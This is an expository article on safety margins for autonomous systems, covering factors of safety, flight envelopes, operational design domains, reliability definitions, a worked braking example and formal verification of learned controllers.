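# Safety Margins Across the Operational Envelope of Autonomous Systems

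## What a safety margin and an operational envelope are

A safety margin is the reserve between what a system can do and what a situation requires of it, or between the system's present state and failure. Engineers have long built such reserves into bridges, boilers and aircraft. The idea is harder to apply to autonomous systems, meaning vehicles, aircraft, robots and software agents that choose their own actions with little or no human control. Much of their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, and they have to work in many different conditions, such as sun and rain, day and night, and light and heavy traffic. The operational envelope is the full set of conditions, including combinations, in which a system's makers intend it to work. A margin measured at one point of the envelope may not exist at another, so saying only that a system "has a margin" does not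 specify where the margin lies or what quantity it refers to.

### Factor of safety and safety margin

The simplest definition of a safety margin comes from structural engineering. If a part can carry a load C before it breaks and carries a load L in service, its safety margin is the difference C − L, and its factor of safety is the ratio C/L. A hook that breaks at 3,000 kg and carries 2,000 kg has a margin of 1,000 kg and a factor of safety of 1.5. Usage varies between industries. In aerospace, "margin" often means the strength that remains after the designer has applied the required factor of safety, so a part with zero margin just meets the requirement and can still carry well more than the loads of normal service.

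For airliners, the factor is a legal requirement. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the ultimate load at 1.5 times the limit load, which is the largest load that designers expect in service. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

Airbus ran this test in Toulouse on a full-scale A380 airframe built for the purpose. According to FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 test wing breaks just below ultimate load target*, engineers bent the wing by 7.4 m before it broke at between 1.45 and 1.5 times the limit load, the worst load of ordinary service. The wing had a reserve of at least 45% above the limit load but fell up to 3% short of the required 1.5 times that load, so its margin was large or slightly negative depending on which load the engineer subtracted. Alain Garcia, who led engineering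 at Airbus, said the company's calculations had already shown no margin at ultimate load because Airbus had been saving weight. He expected to make essentially no changes to production aircraft, although a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list notes in *QF 32 and the Airbus A380* that Airbus did strengthen the structure. Airbus's computer model of the structure had predicted the breaking point to within about 3%.

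### The flight envelope

A single load figure is enough for a hook, but the load on an aircraft depends on its speed and how hard it is manoeuvring, so engineers draw the permitted combinations as a region on a chart, called the flight envelope. Embry-Riddle's textbook chapter *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts* describes the usual chart, with airspeed on the horizontal axis and load factor on the vertical axis. The load factor, n, is lift divided by weight. It equals 1 in level flight and 1/cos φ in a level turn at bank angle φ, so a turn banked at 60 degrees doubles the load on the wing.

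At low speed, the envelope ends at the stall, where the wing can no longer produce the lift the manoeuvre needs. The stall speed rises with the square root of the load factor. An aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in level flight stalls at about 141 knots in the 60-degree turn and at about 158 knots at a load factor of 2.5. The upper and lower edges are structural limits, usually load factors of +2.5 and −1.0 for large airliners. At high speed, the envelope ends at the airspeed beyond which the aircraft risks structural damage or loss of control.

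At 120 knots, the same aircraft is inside the envelope in level flight but outside it at a load factor of 2, even though that load factor is allowed at higher speeds. Separate limits on speed and load factor would not rule out this combination. The American aviation regulator, the FAA (2002), therefore requires adequate strength at each combination of airspeed and load factor on and within the envelope's boundary. In July, the FAA (2026) still listed the section containing this requirement, along with the 1.5 factor of safety. In these rules, the envelope sets the demands that the structure must meet, and the factor of safety sets how much strength it must have beyond them.

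Strictly, this chart applies to only one aircraft weight, and engineers draw a second version for gusts, whose effect on the load factor grows in proportion to airspeed. Each further condition adds an axis. An aircraft structure needs only a few axes, all of them physical quantities that instruments can measure, whereas a car in city traffic needs many more, including some that are hard to measure.

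### Operational design domain, operational profile, learned component

In automated driving, the written description of the operational envelope is called the operational design domain, or ODD. BSI's vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from SAE J3016, the field's terminology standard. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* gives the example of a motorway system whose ODD is a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions only. Standards for writing an ODD include the one in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*.

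Under guidance from the University of York, an ODD also commits the developer to a vehicle that drives safely inside the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe within the stated conditions may have to narrow them.

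The ODD lists conditions, and the operational profile records how often each one occurs in use. Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone system in which 18% of operations are answered voice calls to people without a pager, 17% are unanswered calls of the same kind, and 15% are fax calls, with the rest divided among other operations. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a more general notation, dividing all the demands on a system into K groups of similar difficulty and writing the profile as a list of probabilities (p₁, …, p_K), one per group. For a car, the groups might be dry days, dry nights, wet days and wet nights.

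The profile depends on the user as well as the product. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that two people can run the same program and face different probabilities of failure because one of them supplies the inputs that trigger a fault much more often. The effect can be very large. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each appeared, on average, about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that appears every five years would lower it by 0.2.

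A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. A typical example is the network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) observes that older expert systems laid out their reasoning as explicit rules that a person could inspect. If a rule tells a car to brake whenever its radar reports an object closer than 40 m, anyone who reads the rule knows where the behaviour changes. Training produces no such rule. Developers choose a network, a set of labelled examples and a measure of error. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's numerical weights, often many millions of them, until the error on the examples is low, but none of those weights stands for "pedestrian in a dark coat, 60 m away, in rain".

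The component still has limits. Its response to each input is either right or wrong, so a failure boundary, which divides success from failure, runs through the space of conditions. Nobody designed this boundary, and in practice nobody can read it off the weights, so engineers have to look for it by testing. Ordinary software also has undiscovered limits. A fault in a fixed program produces the same failure every time the same input arrives in the same state, and, as Zhao stresses, the uncertainty lies partly with the assessor, who does not know which inputs those are. But that assessor can reason from the source code, and an engineer assessing a wing can start from a stress model. The assessor of a learned component has much less to start from. The component's ODD does not show where the boundary lies, because an ODD records where the developers intend the system to work, which they can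 write down before training anything.

Researchers therefore tend to describe these limits statistically. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) models the failures of a learned sign detector in an emergency braking system as random events, whose probability is the long-run share of images that the detector gets wrong. *CUBICS* (2026) gives each set of operating conditions its own failure rate. It simulates a perception component in eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, with failure most likely on a wet, windy night, and tests whether a record of successes and failures over 5,000 operating cycles is enough to recover the failure rate of each combination. The researchers could check the results because they had set the eight rates themselves, but the true rates for a component on a real road are unknown.

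### What reliability presupposes

A failure rate provides most of what is needed to state a system's reliability, which has an exact meaning in engineering. Lyu's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on software reliability, defines it as the probability that software will run without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. The entry *reliability* (2015) in Electropedia, the international electrotechnical vocabulary, gives a similar definition for equipment of all kinds. In that definition, the interval can also be a distance or a number of cycles, and the conditions to state include stress levels and maintenance.

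*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) spells out three things the definition presupposes: a definition of failure, an operational profile, and a bounded set of operating conditions. Without all three, the probability has no clear meaning. If a car is said to fail on one trip in 100,000, someone has to decide whether an emergency stop that ends 20 cm from a pedestrian counts as a failure. They also have to specify the mix of trips, since 100,000 trips to the shops at noon are weak evidence about commuting on winter evenings. And unless the conditions have a boundary, nobody can tell whether a crash in a snowstorm counts against the claim or falls outside it. Pan and colleagues also require documented evidence, which they consider valid only while the conditions stay materially unchanged.

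Regulators must also decide what counts as failure. UN News (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted rules requiring automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. This standard is based on comparison with a person, whereas the aircraft rules use a fixed ratio. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), the draft regulation, received on 28 July, was still open to objection for six months.

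Researchers disagree about whether the classical definition also suits software agents. Rabanser and colleagues think it does not transfer directly, because all three of its presuppositions are in doubt. An agent that uses a language model to carry out tasks can reach the right result by an unsafe route, it can meet web pages and tools that nobody listed in advance, and the software around it keeps changing. They propose measuring aspects of behaviour now and formalising later. Zhao sees many of the same difficulties but concludes that the meaning of reliability should stay as it is and the modelling should improve. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) also applies the classical definitions to language models. The disagreement is mostly about the order of work, since Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as a first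 step towards formal ones. Cars are an easier case than agents, because an ODD at least sets limits on the conditions.

### A braking example

The following example is illustrative: the figures are round ones and describe no particular vehicle. A car travels at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. A learned component detects the obstacle at some distance, the car takes 0.5 s to react, and it then brakes at a constant deceleration a. It covers 0.5v metres while reacting and v²/2a metres while braking, so that

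margin = detection range − (0.5v + v²/2a).

Detection range is the capacity here and stopping distance is the demand. On a dry road the car brakes at 7 m/s² and needs 10 + 28.6 = 38.6 m to stop. On a wet road it brakes at only 4 m/s² and needs 10 + 50 = 60 m.

| Condition | Detection range | Stopping distance | Safety margin | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 80 m | 38.6 m | about +41 m | 2.07 |
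| Dry night | 50 m | 38.6 m | about +11 m | 1.30 |
| Wet day | 75 m | 60 m | +15 m | 1.25 |
| Wet night | 45 m | 60 m | −15 m | 0.75 |

The worst-condition margin is the smallest margin anywhere in the operational envelope. Here it is −15 m, on a wet night, when the car has 35 m left to brake after it has reacted and hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s (39 km/h). An engineer who tested darkness on a dry road and rain in daylight would have found a positive margin both times, because the dry-day margin of 41 m is larger than either the 30 m lost to darkness or the roughly 26 m lost to rain. On a wet night the two losses add up to more than 41 m. The plain average of the four margins is about +13 m, even though the car crashes in one of the four conditions.

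The choice between a ratio and a difference also affects which condition appears more dangerous. The dry night has a smaller margin in metres than the wet day but a larger factor of safety.

Engineers can calculate stopping distance from speed, reaction time and tyre grip, all of which they can measure. The detection ranges depend on a learned component, so engineers would have to find them by testing. A real detector's range would also vary from one wet night to another with the obstacle's colour, glare from oncoming headlights, and many other factors that the table's four rows leave out.

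This car's margin can be defined in several ways. One is its spare capacity over demand, measured as the metres of detection range beyond the stopping distance. Another is the distance to the nearest failure, or how far the weather, the light or the camera image would have to change before a safe stop became a collision. For a reliability engineer, the margin is the gap between the probability of a collision, given how and where people drive the car, and a target which that probability must stay below. Some researchers prefer to set a threshold for each of several properties, such as accuracy, consistency and robustness, and say the car has a margin if it clears them all. Others treat the margin as something the car maintains while it drives, using a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that watches the system and slows the car when the margin gets too small.

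## The margin as spare capacity over demand

Structural engineers argue for spare capacity because a designer's list of known loads, materials and ways of failing is never complete. Spare strength also helps against whatever is missing from the list.

The philosopher Hansson makes this case most fully in *Safe Design* (2006). He starts from decision theory's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they are unknown or known only roughly, as in almost all engineering design. He writes that, by standard accounts, a safety factor has to cover higher loads than foreseen, worse material than foreseen, imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error.

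Statistics can describe the first two up to a point. Test results for a material often fit two probability curves equally well, and these agree in the middle but diverge widely at the extremes, where the rare weak parts lie. For the other three there is little data, and a calculation can hardly account for the possibility that it is itself wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who has a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship and calculates that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per life saved. He thinks a good engineer would still fit the lifeboats, because the analysis may be wrong and leaving them out would then be disastrous.

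A reserve protects against an unforeseen event only if the event draws on the quantity held in reserve. Hansson notes that each safety factor typically guards against one mechanism, so a part may need one factor for permanent deformation and another for fatigue.

### Four strategies and their translation into machine learning

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorted 24 principles from the safety literature into four strategies, one of which is reserves. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) looked for a counterpart to each strategy in machine learning, and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) extended the work to robots and vehicles.

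| Strategy | Engineering example | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can interpret, using only features that cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A beam that can carry more than its design load | A limit on how far a model's risk exceeds the best achievable risk |
| Safe failure | A fuse, or a dead man's switch on a train | A "reject option", where the model declines to answer and a person decides |
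| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings | Code and data open to audit, and interfaces that guide non-specialists |

The entry for reserves needs some explanation. In machine learning, the risk R of a model h is its average cost of error over the data it will meet. Training keeps the average error low on a sample of data. Varshney objects that the sample may come from the wrong distribution or may leave large regions empty, and that a system which makes only a few decisions cannot count on its errors averaging out. He collects these unknowns in a parameter θ, which might stand for the mix of wet and dry roads a car will meet. R(h, θ) is then the model's risk for a given θ, and R*(θ) is the risk of the best model anyone could have built knowing θ. The designer looks for a model that limits or minimises one of two quantities:

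max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ), or max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)].

The ratio of a model's error rate to the lowest achievable rate acts as a safety factor, and the difference between the two rates acts as a safety margin. These measures can rank models differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best possible detector misses 1% of pedestrians on dry roads and 8% on wet ones. Detector A misses 2% and 12%, and detector B misses 4% and 10%. A is better by worst-case ratio, at 2 against 4 for B, but B is better by worst-case difference, at 3 percentage points against 4 for A.

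Neither quantity is a reserve in the structural sense, because both compare a model with the best possible model rather than with a demand. If safe driving required a detector to miss no more than 5% of pedestrians, A and B would both fail on wet roads, and so would the best possible detector, despite its perfect ratio of 1. Like a structural reserve, the maximum over θ in the formulas does protect against a bad case without assigning it a probability. But it covers only the possibilities that the designer included in θ, and so leaves out the unforeseen ones, which were Hansson's main reason for having a reserve.

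### The gap between training and operation

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) applies Varshney's strategies to self-driving cars. It describes the safety margin as the difference between a model's performance on its training set and in operation, and proposes improving the margin by making models more robust.

Taken literally, this definition means the margin can shrink as a system becomes safer. A detector that finds 99% of pedestrians in training and 90% on the road has a gap of 9 percentage points. If robustness training raises the road figure to 95%, the car becomes safer, but the gap shrinks to 4 points. A detector that finds 60% in both settings has no gap but is useless.

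The gap is better understood as a loss of capacity, like the deduction an engineer makes because material in service may be weaker than the test samples. If the requirement is 85%, the first detector appears to have a margin of 14 points on the training data, but the 9-point gap reduces it to 5 on the road. The gap is therefore worth measuring, but it becomes part of a margin only once someone has set a requirement.

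A later survey, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni et al., 2021), uses clearer terms. It calls the strategy "enhancing performance and robustness" and defines "distributional error" as the increase in a model's error under distribution shift, that is, when the data in use differ from the training data.

### The principle of margin

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability is a new science*, put the requirement into the definition itself. They want to rest reliability engineering on three axioms, and the first, the principle of margin, is

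M = m(P, P_th),

where P is the measured performance, P_th is the threshold set by users or standards, and m is a function that measures the distance between them, counted as negative when the system falls short. In the simplest case M is P − P_th, or P_th − P for quantities such as reaction time, where less is better. The second axiom is that performance degrades over time, depending on internal variables such as materials and external ones such as temperature. The third defines reliability as the possibility that the margin stays positive when both performance and threshold are uncertain.

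The braking car fits this scheme well, with P as the detection range and P_th as the stopping distance. On a wet day, M = 75 − 60 = +15 m. The internal variables include the network's weights and the camera, and the external ones include rain, light and the pedestrian's clothing. P can fall over the years as the lens gets scratched and the traffic changes, even though the weights do not wear out, and worn tyres raise P_th. The third axiom matters most for a learned component. If the detection range on wet days followed a normal distribution with a mean of 75 m and a standard deviation of 10 m, it would fall short of 60 m in about 7% of approaches, even with an average margin of 15 m.

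The formula leaves the engineer with the hard choice of what P should be. Many scores for AI systems do not allow subtraction. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposed method for certifying care robots, rates some abilities on a four-point scale from inadequate to excellent. A robot rated 4 where the task needs 3 is one level above the requirement, but nobody knows whether that step is as large as the one from 2 to 3. The method therefore uses such scales only to decide pass or fail, and allows subtraction for physical quantities and success rates. A robot that helps a patient from bed to wheelchair must respond to unexpected forces within 200 ms, so one that responds in 150 ms has 50 ms to spare. The method still requires little evidence. The minimum for force control is 20 complete transfers, and Eide and Holt acknowledge that 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate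 of about 14%.

### Safety factors or probabilities

Engineers who can estimate the probability that a margin stays positive may reasonably ask why they still need a safety factor. The main complaint against safety factors is that the same factor can correspond to different levels of safety. Take a part whose average strength is 1.5 times its average load. If strength and load each vary normally with a standard deviation of 10% of their mean, the part fails about 0.3% of the time. If the standard deviation of strength is instead 20% of its mean, the part fails nearly 6% of the time, even though the factor is still 1.5.

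del Rosario, Fenrich and Iaccarino (2018), in *Cutting the Double Loop*, examined the problem in a simulation of a hollow cylinder under tension. They fixed the true distribution of the material's strength, drew limited samples from it as a materials laboratory would, and worked out the wall thickness from each sample, repeating the procedure 1,000 times. One method followed the American rules for commercial aircraft, which combine a deliberately low estimate of strength with the factor of 1.5. It made the cylinder thicker than necessary when the target was 99% reliability, and too thin when the target was one failure in ten million. The researchers acknowledge that the rules were never meant to control failure probabilities.

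A purely probabilistic method also had trouble because it treated the sample's mean and spread as the true values. At realistic sample sizes, too many of its cylinders missed the target reliability. The researchers added back a margin just large enough to reach that target at a chosen confidence level. They do not claim that this margin covers "unknown unknowns".

Vrouwenvelder argues in *Reliability based structural design* that a Bayesian approach, in which probabilities can express degrees of belief, should be able to handle all the uncertainties involved, although he adds that current practice still uses other safety concepts. But the probabilities are difficult to choose. According to *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, two more or less equally justifiable probabilistic codes can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude. Doorn and Hansson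 (2011) conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that engineers need both probabilistic analysis and safety factors. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but in most applications it cannot give an objective probability of failure, and safety factors remain indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

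It is hard to establish how well factors deal with such dangers. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that the real reserves of most structures are unknown because most structures never collapse. The A380 wing is an exception, since Airbus broke it on purpose. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing about European building codes, doubt that factors protect against human error. They argue that adjusting the factors mostly affects cost and serviceability, while the greatest danger to the public is gross error in design or construction. The arithmetic supports them for large errors, since a beam designed with a factor of 1.5 but built at half its intended strength has a factor of 0.75.

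Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, make the more modest claim that safety factors are decision methods rather than criteria of rightness. This seems the most defensible position. A factor is a reasonable way to act on incomplete data, but a structure that meets it may still be unsafe. It also follows that a factor suited to airliner wings is no guide to the right factor for a pedestrian detector.

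### The missing load axis

The main objection to applying this view to learned components concerns the load. A hook that holds 3,000 kg also holds 2,000 kg, so one test at a high load covers all the lower ones, and adding steel raises the breaking point. Nuclear engineers rely on a similar ordering. A technical note from the OECD describes how they analyse a chosen set of accidents under conservative assumptions, so that these cases bound others they do not analyse.

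A learned component may have no such ordering. *Safe AI* (2022) explains that relatively small changes to the input can often alter its output. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that where training examples are sparse, the boundary between answers may depend entirely on assumptions built into the model, which makes distance from that boundary "fairly meaningless". A detector trained on many dry days and on recordings made specially in heavy rain, but on very little drizzle at dusk, might do worst in the drizzle, and a test in heavy rain would not reveal this.

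Conventional software has a related problem. *The "Small" Change Fallacy for autonomous system safety* (2019) warns that changing one character in the source code can cause a catastrophic failure. In the dialogue *Miscomputation in software* (2017), one speaker would like software to have safety factors and another admits to having no idea how to calculate one. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that safety methods for hardware assume parts fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software failures are systematic. They have a definite cause in the design and disappear only when somebody changes the design. Khlaaf argues that this limitation is at least as severe for learned models. Thicker steel makes a beam stronger against every load of the same kind, but a network has no equivalent of thickness. More training data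 may improve its average performance without improving its performance in some conditions.

The objection can be overstated. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), nobody can prove any general property of a large neural network over a set of inputs, because an arbitrarily small change in the input might completely change the output. Mohseni and colleagues note that formal verification is much less of a problem for shallow and linear models working on simple sensor data. Small perturbations are also usually changes to inputs such as pixel values, so they do not establish that a detector fails in drizzle and copes with a downpour. Only measurements in different weather could show that. A detector's average success rate may well fall steadily as rain gets heavier, even if its answers on individual images flip back and forth. The ordering of conditions by difficulty follows from mechanics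 for a hook, but an engineer who looks for one in a component like a detector has to confirm it by testing the conditions in between.

### Margins in metres and seconds

Engineers who want to keep the idea of spare capacity can reply that the margin belongs to the whole system and is measured in a quantity such as distance or time. Values of these quantities still run from less to more, whatever the network does. On a wet night, the car in the braking example detects an obstacle at 45 m but needs 60 m to stop from 20 m/s. At about 17 m/s, its stopping distance equals its detection distance. At 15 m/s, it needs just under 36 m to stop and has a margin of about 9 m. For a factor of safety of 1.5, it must slow to about 13.6 m/s (49 km/h). Speed works as a load axis here because, on a given road, a slower car always stops in a shorter distance.

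*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) develops this approach for robots whose sensors reveal obstacles as they move. It sets a distance margin large enough that no sensor update reveals an obstacle too close to avoid. For a simple robot that can brake, the margin is on the order of v²/2u, where v is the top speed and u is the maximum braking deceleration. The braking term in the car's stopping distance is the same expression. For a vehicle that cannot stop, the margin depends on how tightly it can turn.

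Even a correct distance leaves some problems. A robot that could avoid either of two newly revealed obstacles may be unable to avoid both, since swerving around one can take it into the other. The robot also relies on a network's learned boundary between safe and unsafe states, and learning errors may put that boundary in the wrong place. The developers must then check the boundary each time the sensors update or add a further margin to it. To size that margin they need to know how wrong the network can be, so they face the original difficulty again in a smaller part of the system.

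A generous margin can create new dangers. *Is it safe?*, a thesis on safety factors, discusses such countervailing risks. A car that brakes hard for every shadow, for example, is more likely to be hit from behind. For this reason, Eide and Holt require that noise in the force sensors cause fewer than one unnecessary interruption per 100 transfers.

The hardest problem is the car's detection range, which the calculation above takes as 45 m. If the detector misses a pedestrian altogether, the range is zero and no speed gives a positive margin. Driving more slowly gives the detector more images in which to find the pedestrian, which helps if the misses are independent, but much less if the network misses the same dark coat in every image. To judge how much reserve is enough, an engineer would need to know how far the coat, the light or the rain could change before the detector missed the pedestrian.

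## The margin as distance to the nearest failure

In formal verification and robust machine learning, the margin is the size of the smallest change that turns a success into a failure. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a given property. Robust machine learning aims to build networks that still answer correctly when their inputs change.

Let x be a point, such as a camera image, a set of weather conditions or the position and speed of a car. Let F be the set of points at which the system fails, and let d(x, x′) measure how different two points are. The margin at x is

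m(x) = min over x′ in F of d(x, x′),

and the margin of the whole system is the smallest such value over the operational envelope E:

M = min over x in E of m(x).

If the system already fails at x, m(x) is negative, and its magnitude is the distance to the nearest success. M is the worst-condition margin, expressed as a distance.

For the braking car, the choice of d determines whether the dry night or the wet day has the smaller margin. Suppose that only the tyres' grip can change. The car could lose about 4.1 m/s² of braking on the dry day, 2.0 m/s² on the dry night and 0.9 m/s² on the wet day before it hit the obstacle. On the wet night, it is already 1.7 m/s² short of the braking it needs. The wet day therefore has a smaller margin than the dry night when d measures lost grip, but a larger one when d measures spare detection range in metres.

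Computing m(x) exactly would mean checking every point near x, which is impossible for an input such as an image, so researchers bound it from two sides. A proof that nothing within distance r fails shows that the margin is at least r, and a failure at distance r shows that it is at most r.

### Certified radius

Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound on the margin for image classifiers of any size, because it uses only the network's outputs. Methods that analyze the network's internals can handle only a limited number of neurons or changing input values, as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*.

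The method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image, many times over, and has the network classify each noisy copy. The most common answer, A, becomes the output. If A has probability pA and the runner-up, B, has probability pB, no change to the image shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the output. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. R is the certified radius.

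The formula follows from a worst-case argument. Changing the image by a length r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the cloud moves straight from the region classified as A towards the region classified as B. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), the probability of B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ), and the two are equal when r = R.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. R is a Euclidean distance between images, usually with pixel values from 0 to 1.

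The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and the smoothed classifier has to process many noisy copies of each image. The certificate also relies on sampling. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same answer, the sample only supports pA ≥ 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. Raising σ would increase the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but noisier images are harder to classify, so pA tends to fall.

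### The robustness value of a temporal-logic requirement

Whether a car drives safely depends on a whole trip, not on one image. Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually", "and" and "or". For each requirement, it assigns a trip a robustness value, ρ, that is positive if the trip meets the requirement and negative if it does not.

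For the requirement "always stay more than 2 m from the obstacle", ρ is the smallest value of (gap − 2 m) during the trip. If the closest approach was 5 m, ρ is 3 m, and the trip would still have met the requirement if every gap had been less than 3 m smaller. In general, ρ is the minimum over time for "always" and the maximum over time for "eventually". For "A and B", ρ is the smaller of the values for A and B, and for "A or B" it is the larger.

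A trip breaks "A and B" if it breaks either part, so the distance to the nearest failing trip is the smaller of the distances for A and B. A large surplus in B therefore cannot make up for a shortfall in A. A trip breaks "A or B" only if it breaks both parts. The nearest trip that does so may be further away than either distance alone, so the larger of the two distances is only a lower bound on the margin for "A or B".

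Taking the smaller value makes sense only if the two values have comparable units. Suppose the car must also never brake harder than 8 m/s², and its braking peaked at 7 m/s². The two robustness values are 3 (in metres) and 1 (in m/s²), so braking appears closer to failure. If the engineer records the gap in kilometres, the values for the same trip become 0.003 and 1, and the gap appears closer to failure. A common remedy is to divide each value by its expected variation. If gaps typically vary by 2 m between trips and peak braking by 0.5 m/s², the scaled values are 1.5 and 2, and the gap is closer to failure. Scaling never changes the sign, so the car passes in every version, but the size of the margin and which requirement limits it depend on the chosen scales.

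Both values must also allow for the same perturbations, or the smaller one can miss a failure caused by a combination of them, such as wet conditions at night for the braking car. Gain and phase margins in control engineering have a similar problem because each varies only one property of a feedback loop, whereas a disk margin varies gain and phase together.

### The reachability value

The present gap to an obstacle can be a misleading distance to failure. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car that has not yet hit anything but is already going too fast to brake in time. The reachability value takes the future into account. If l(x) is the distance from state x to the nearest failure state, then

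V(x) = max over controls of [min over time of l(x(t))].

V(x) is the closest the system comes to failure under the best possible control. If gusts or other drivers can interfere, the usual definition assumes they do so in the worst possible way.

On the wet night, the braking car is 35 m from the obstacle when its reaction time ends, so l is 35 m. But it needs 50 m to stop, so V is −15 m, the same as its margin in the earlier table. That table assumed the car could only brake. If it could also swerve into a free lane, V might be positive.

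States with a negative V belong to what Kresse and colleagues call the losing set, from which failure is eventually unavoidable. They note that computing this set exactly can be intractable, and that for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can always decide whether a state belongs to it. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability usually computes V on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 values, but six need a trillion. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the method to controllers that rely on uncertain estimates of the system's state.

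V also describes the best possible controller, but a learned controller may brake later than it should. Engineers must analyse the learned controller and the vehicle together to find the car's actual margin.

### Verifying neural-network controllers in closed loop

In a closed loop, the controller's action changes the vehicle's state, and the new state determines the next action. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), computing exactly which states such a system can reach is generally intractable when the controller is a neural network. Verification tools instead compute a larger set at each time step that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state. If this larger set never includes a failure state, the system is safe from every starting state considered. If it includes one, the result is inconclusive, because the system might never reach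 that state. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, notes that early methods often greatly overestimated the reachable set.

A proof attempt returns "yes" or "unknown", not a distance. An engineer can get a lower bound on the margin by repeating the proof with a larger starting region or larger disturbances until it fails.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared their tool, CLIPPER, with five others on standard benchmark tasks, using a desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card. The table lists the eight tasks in which the safety or goal requirement holds, so a proof is possible.

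| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 0.5 s | 10.0 s |
| Stabilising a cart | 4 | 300 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 192 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Simple car model ("unicycle") | 4 | 500 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 128 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Robot navigation, adversarial training | 4 | 128 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
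| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | none | none |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | none | none |

In the cruise-control task, a car follows another that brakes abruptly and must keep a gap of at least 10 m plus 1.4 times its own speed in metres per second. The proof covers every starting state in a small region, but only for the next five seconds. CLIPPER verified the unicycle in 79 seconds, while an older tool took about four and a half hours. Both tools verified the navigation controller much faster when it had been trained adversarially, that is, on deliberately difficult inputs.

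No tool managed the docking task, which has four state variables, so the number of variables alone does not decide whether a proof succeeds. The shape of the computed sets is one source of difficulty. CLIPPER encloses the reachable states in a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. When the true set rotates, the box has to include corners that contain no reachable states, and this excess accumulates from step to step.

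These controllers receive numbers such as speed and distance, but Akinwande and colleagues also examined an emergency braking system that uses a camera. An earlier study had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided, neither proved safe nor shown to fail. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, leaving 2,752 undecided. The image-based experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Some cells needed no analysis of the network because drag would stop the car in time even if the controller never braked.

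When a proof fails, Kresse and colleagues try to repair the controller. Correcting the last action before a collision is often too late, so their method steps backwards until it finds an action it can replace with one that allows a safe continuation. It then changes the controller only in the affected regions. The method repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, docking and a simple car. These controllers assign one fixed action to each box of states, which makes them much easier to verify than ordinary networks.

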